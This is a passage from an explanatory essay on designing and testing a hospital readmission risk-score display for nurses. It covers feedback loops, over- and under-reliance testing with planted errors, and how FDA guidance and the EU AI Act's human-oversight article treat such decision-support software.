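The evidence for making AI output easy to check comes mainly from the maze experiments. It is weaker for risk scores, where a list of accurate facts may make the nurse more confident than the facts justify. Each extra line also takes time to read, so the list should be short.

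### What feedback follows

After 30 days, the hospital knows which patients came back. Sending nurses the outcome for each patient could mislead them, because a patient with a 26% risk who stays home doesn't show that the score was wrong. A monthly summary would be better, such as "Of 50 patients with scores between 20% and 30%, 12 came back".

Even the summary becomes misleading once the visits start preventing returns. If nurses visit 100 patients with a 26% risk and prevent half of the returns, only 13 come back, and the tool seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the company then retrains the model on those records, similar patients will get scores near 13%, below the threshold, and nurses will stop visiting the kind of patients the visits helped. To avoid this, the summary should separate patients who got a visit from those who didn't, and the model should take the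 visits into account. When there aren't enough nurses to visit every patient above the threshold, the hospital could randomly choose which of those patients to visit, which would also show how well visits work.

The support for feedback is only suggestive, because few experiments have included it. The costs are the record-keeping and the delay.

### The revised display

After these changes, the nurse writes down her concerns and then sees the following:

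- **Unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days: 26%**
- Of 400 past patients with similar scores, 104 came back. The average for all patients is 12%.
- Hospital policy: consider a home visit at 20% or above.
- Main records used: three hospital stays since March, heart failure, nine medicines.
- Missing: this week's kidney test.
- Not included: help at home, and how the patient feels today.

The revised display omits the rank because nurses could mistake it for a probability. It also omits "High risk" and the red box because they hid the threshold. The third line now states the threshold and whose policy it is. The count in the second line shows which group the percentage is based on. The last three lines give the nurse something to check and remind her of what only she can find out.

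The new display is slower to read. A nurse could read "High risk, 87" in a second, but this version might take fifteen. On a busy ward, some nurses will read only the first line, so the designer should put the most important information there and test how much of the rest people use.

### Testing it before use

The hospital should first run the software without showing anyone the scores, to check that about 26% of the patients who get a 26% score do come back. It can then ask nurses to decide which patients they would visit at home, using past cases with known outcomes from before home visits began. One group of nurses works without the software, another uses the old display and a third uses the new display. The researchers can calculate how the software would do alone by assuming that every patient who scores 20% or above gets a visit.

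Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies only ask whether people do better with AI than without it. Invented results for 100 patients, 12 of whom would come back, show why the other comparisons matter:

| | Visits | Returning patients missed | Needless visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 20 | 7 | 15 | 43 |
| Nurses with "High risk, 87" | 30 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 23 | 43 |
| Software alone | 22 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
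| Nurses with the revised display | 21 | 4 | 13 | 29 |

The old display helps nurses find two more of the patients who will come back, but it also leads to eight more needless visits, so the total cost is the same as with no display. If the revised display had a total cost of 38, it would be better than no display but worse than letting the software decide.

The test must also include wrong outputs. The researchers can plant clear mistakes, such as a score of 45% that counts another patient's hospital stays when the correct score is 8%. They should report nurses' decisions separately for correct and wrong scores, because the overall result depends on how many scores are wrong. Suppose nurses decide well in 85% of cases with a correct score and 50% of cases with a wrong one. They would decide well in about 76% of cases in a test where a quarter of the scores are wrong, but in about 83% of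 cases in real use if only 5% are wrong.

A test of the display should measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a display that makes nurses ignore the software will also reduce over-reliance. Researchers often measure only one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 had a separate measure of over-reliance and 8 had one of under-reliance. Some nurses should give an answer before they see the score, so that researchers can distinguish over-reliance and under-reliance from mistakes the nurses would have made anyway. Other nurses should use the display as they would at work.

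To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, the test needs almost 400 decisions on wrong scores for each display. If each nurse sees four wrong scores, that takes about 100 nurses per display, or somewhat more because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. A single hospital may not have that many nurses. It can still run a smaller test to find out whether nurses misread the screen, but the lack of a significant difference in that test wouldn't prove that the display is safe.

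### What reliance measures miss

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that clinical researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Their position paper has no new data, but it identifies four problems with such tests:

- People can use part of an AI's output, which a count of accepted and rejected answers leaves out.
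- The AI may appear at a different point in the real workflow from where it appeared in the test.
- The AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do.
- Clinicians may find uses that nobody planned, such as using an explanation to talk to a patient.

Suppose a nurse sees the 26% and the nine medicines, decides against a home visit and asks a pharmacist to review the prescriptions. If the patient would have come back without the review, a reliance measure counts the nurse's decision as under-reliance. But two of the medicines may have been making the patient dizzy, and the review may have prevented a fall. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a wrong AI diagnosis may also prompt a doctor to order a test that turns out to help.

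They don't want researchers to abandon reliance measures, and I think they are right. A study of outcomes may need thousands of patients and a year or more, while a test with planted errors can reveal a dangerous display in a week. But the hospital should let nurses in the test describe in their own words what they would do, rather than choose between "visit" and "no visit".

If the display passes, the hospital can randomly assign patients to the old display, the new one or none, and track their outcomes. It should count deaths, the time nurses spend, and returns to any hospital, since fewer returns to this hospital could mean that patients went elsewhere. The trial should continue after the novelty wears off, because the effects of some scores in courts and child protection faded over time.

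### The rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts decision support software if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It uses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
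3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and isn't legally binding. It replaced a version the agency had published three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022.

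The FDA's treatment of risk scores has become more lenient. In 2022, the National Law Review reported, the agency treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which fails the third criterion. A single score still fails it, so the software is legally a device. But at the FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official explained that the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

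How the FDA treats a risk score can depend on the time span the score covers. The agency doesn't plan to enforce its rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the rules apply, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for the prediction. An FDA official added that this concern doesn't apply to every prediction about the next 24 hours.

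This concern comes from the FDA's view of automation bias, which covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says the bias gets worse in urgent situations. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, for this claim. Later evidence on urgency is mixed. Under a countdown, pathologists gave the AI's estimates somewhat more weight but did not reverse more correct judgments. The FDA's approach keeps urgent tools subject to device regulation but doesn't ban them.

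The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing, in plain language, the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies. The software should also put the most important information first and flag missing or unexpected patient data. "High risk, 87" would almost certainly fail. The revised display comes much closer, but the company would still need to provide the validation results. The home-visit tool might then avoid enforcement, as long as it relies on ordinary records and nurses have time to think. However, the FDA intends to regulate a similar tool that predicts hospital stays for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate.

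Developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a score, but FDA officials gave no specific recommendations for how to test this. The guidance is more about making information available than about whether people use it. In the experiments on explanations, people often had the information they needed to catch an error but missed it.

The FDA is considering further rules for medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper treats software that only provides a risk score differently from software that strongly urges an action. That distinction fits the evidence from Kentucky, but the discussion paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

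### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many fields besides medicine. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14* with the 2026 amendments, requires companies to design AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

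These requirements don't apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

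Article 14 doesn't prescribe a format for risk scores or limit how many wrong outputs people may accept. A company could try to meet its automation bias requirement with an on-screen warning or a training session. Neither would probably do much alone, since people who learned that an AI was overconfident rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. A test with planted errors would be better evidence that people can oversee the system effectively.
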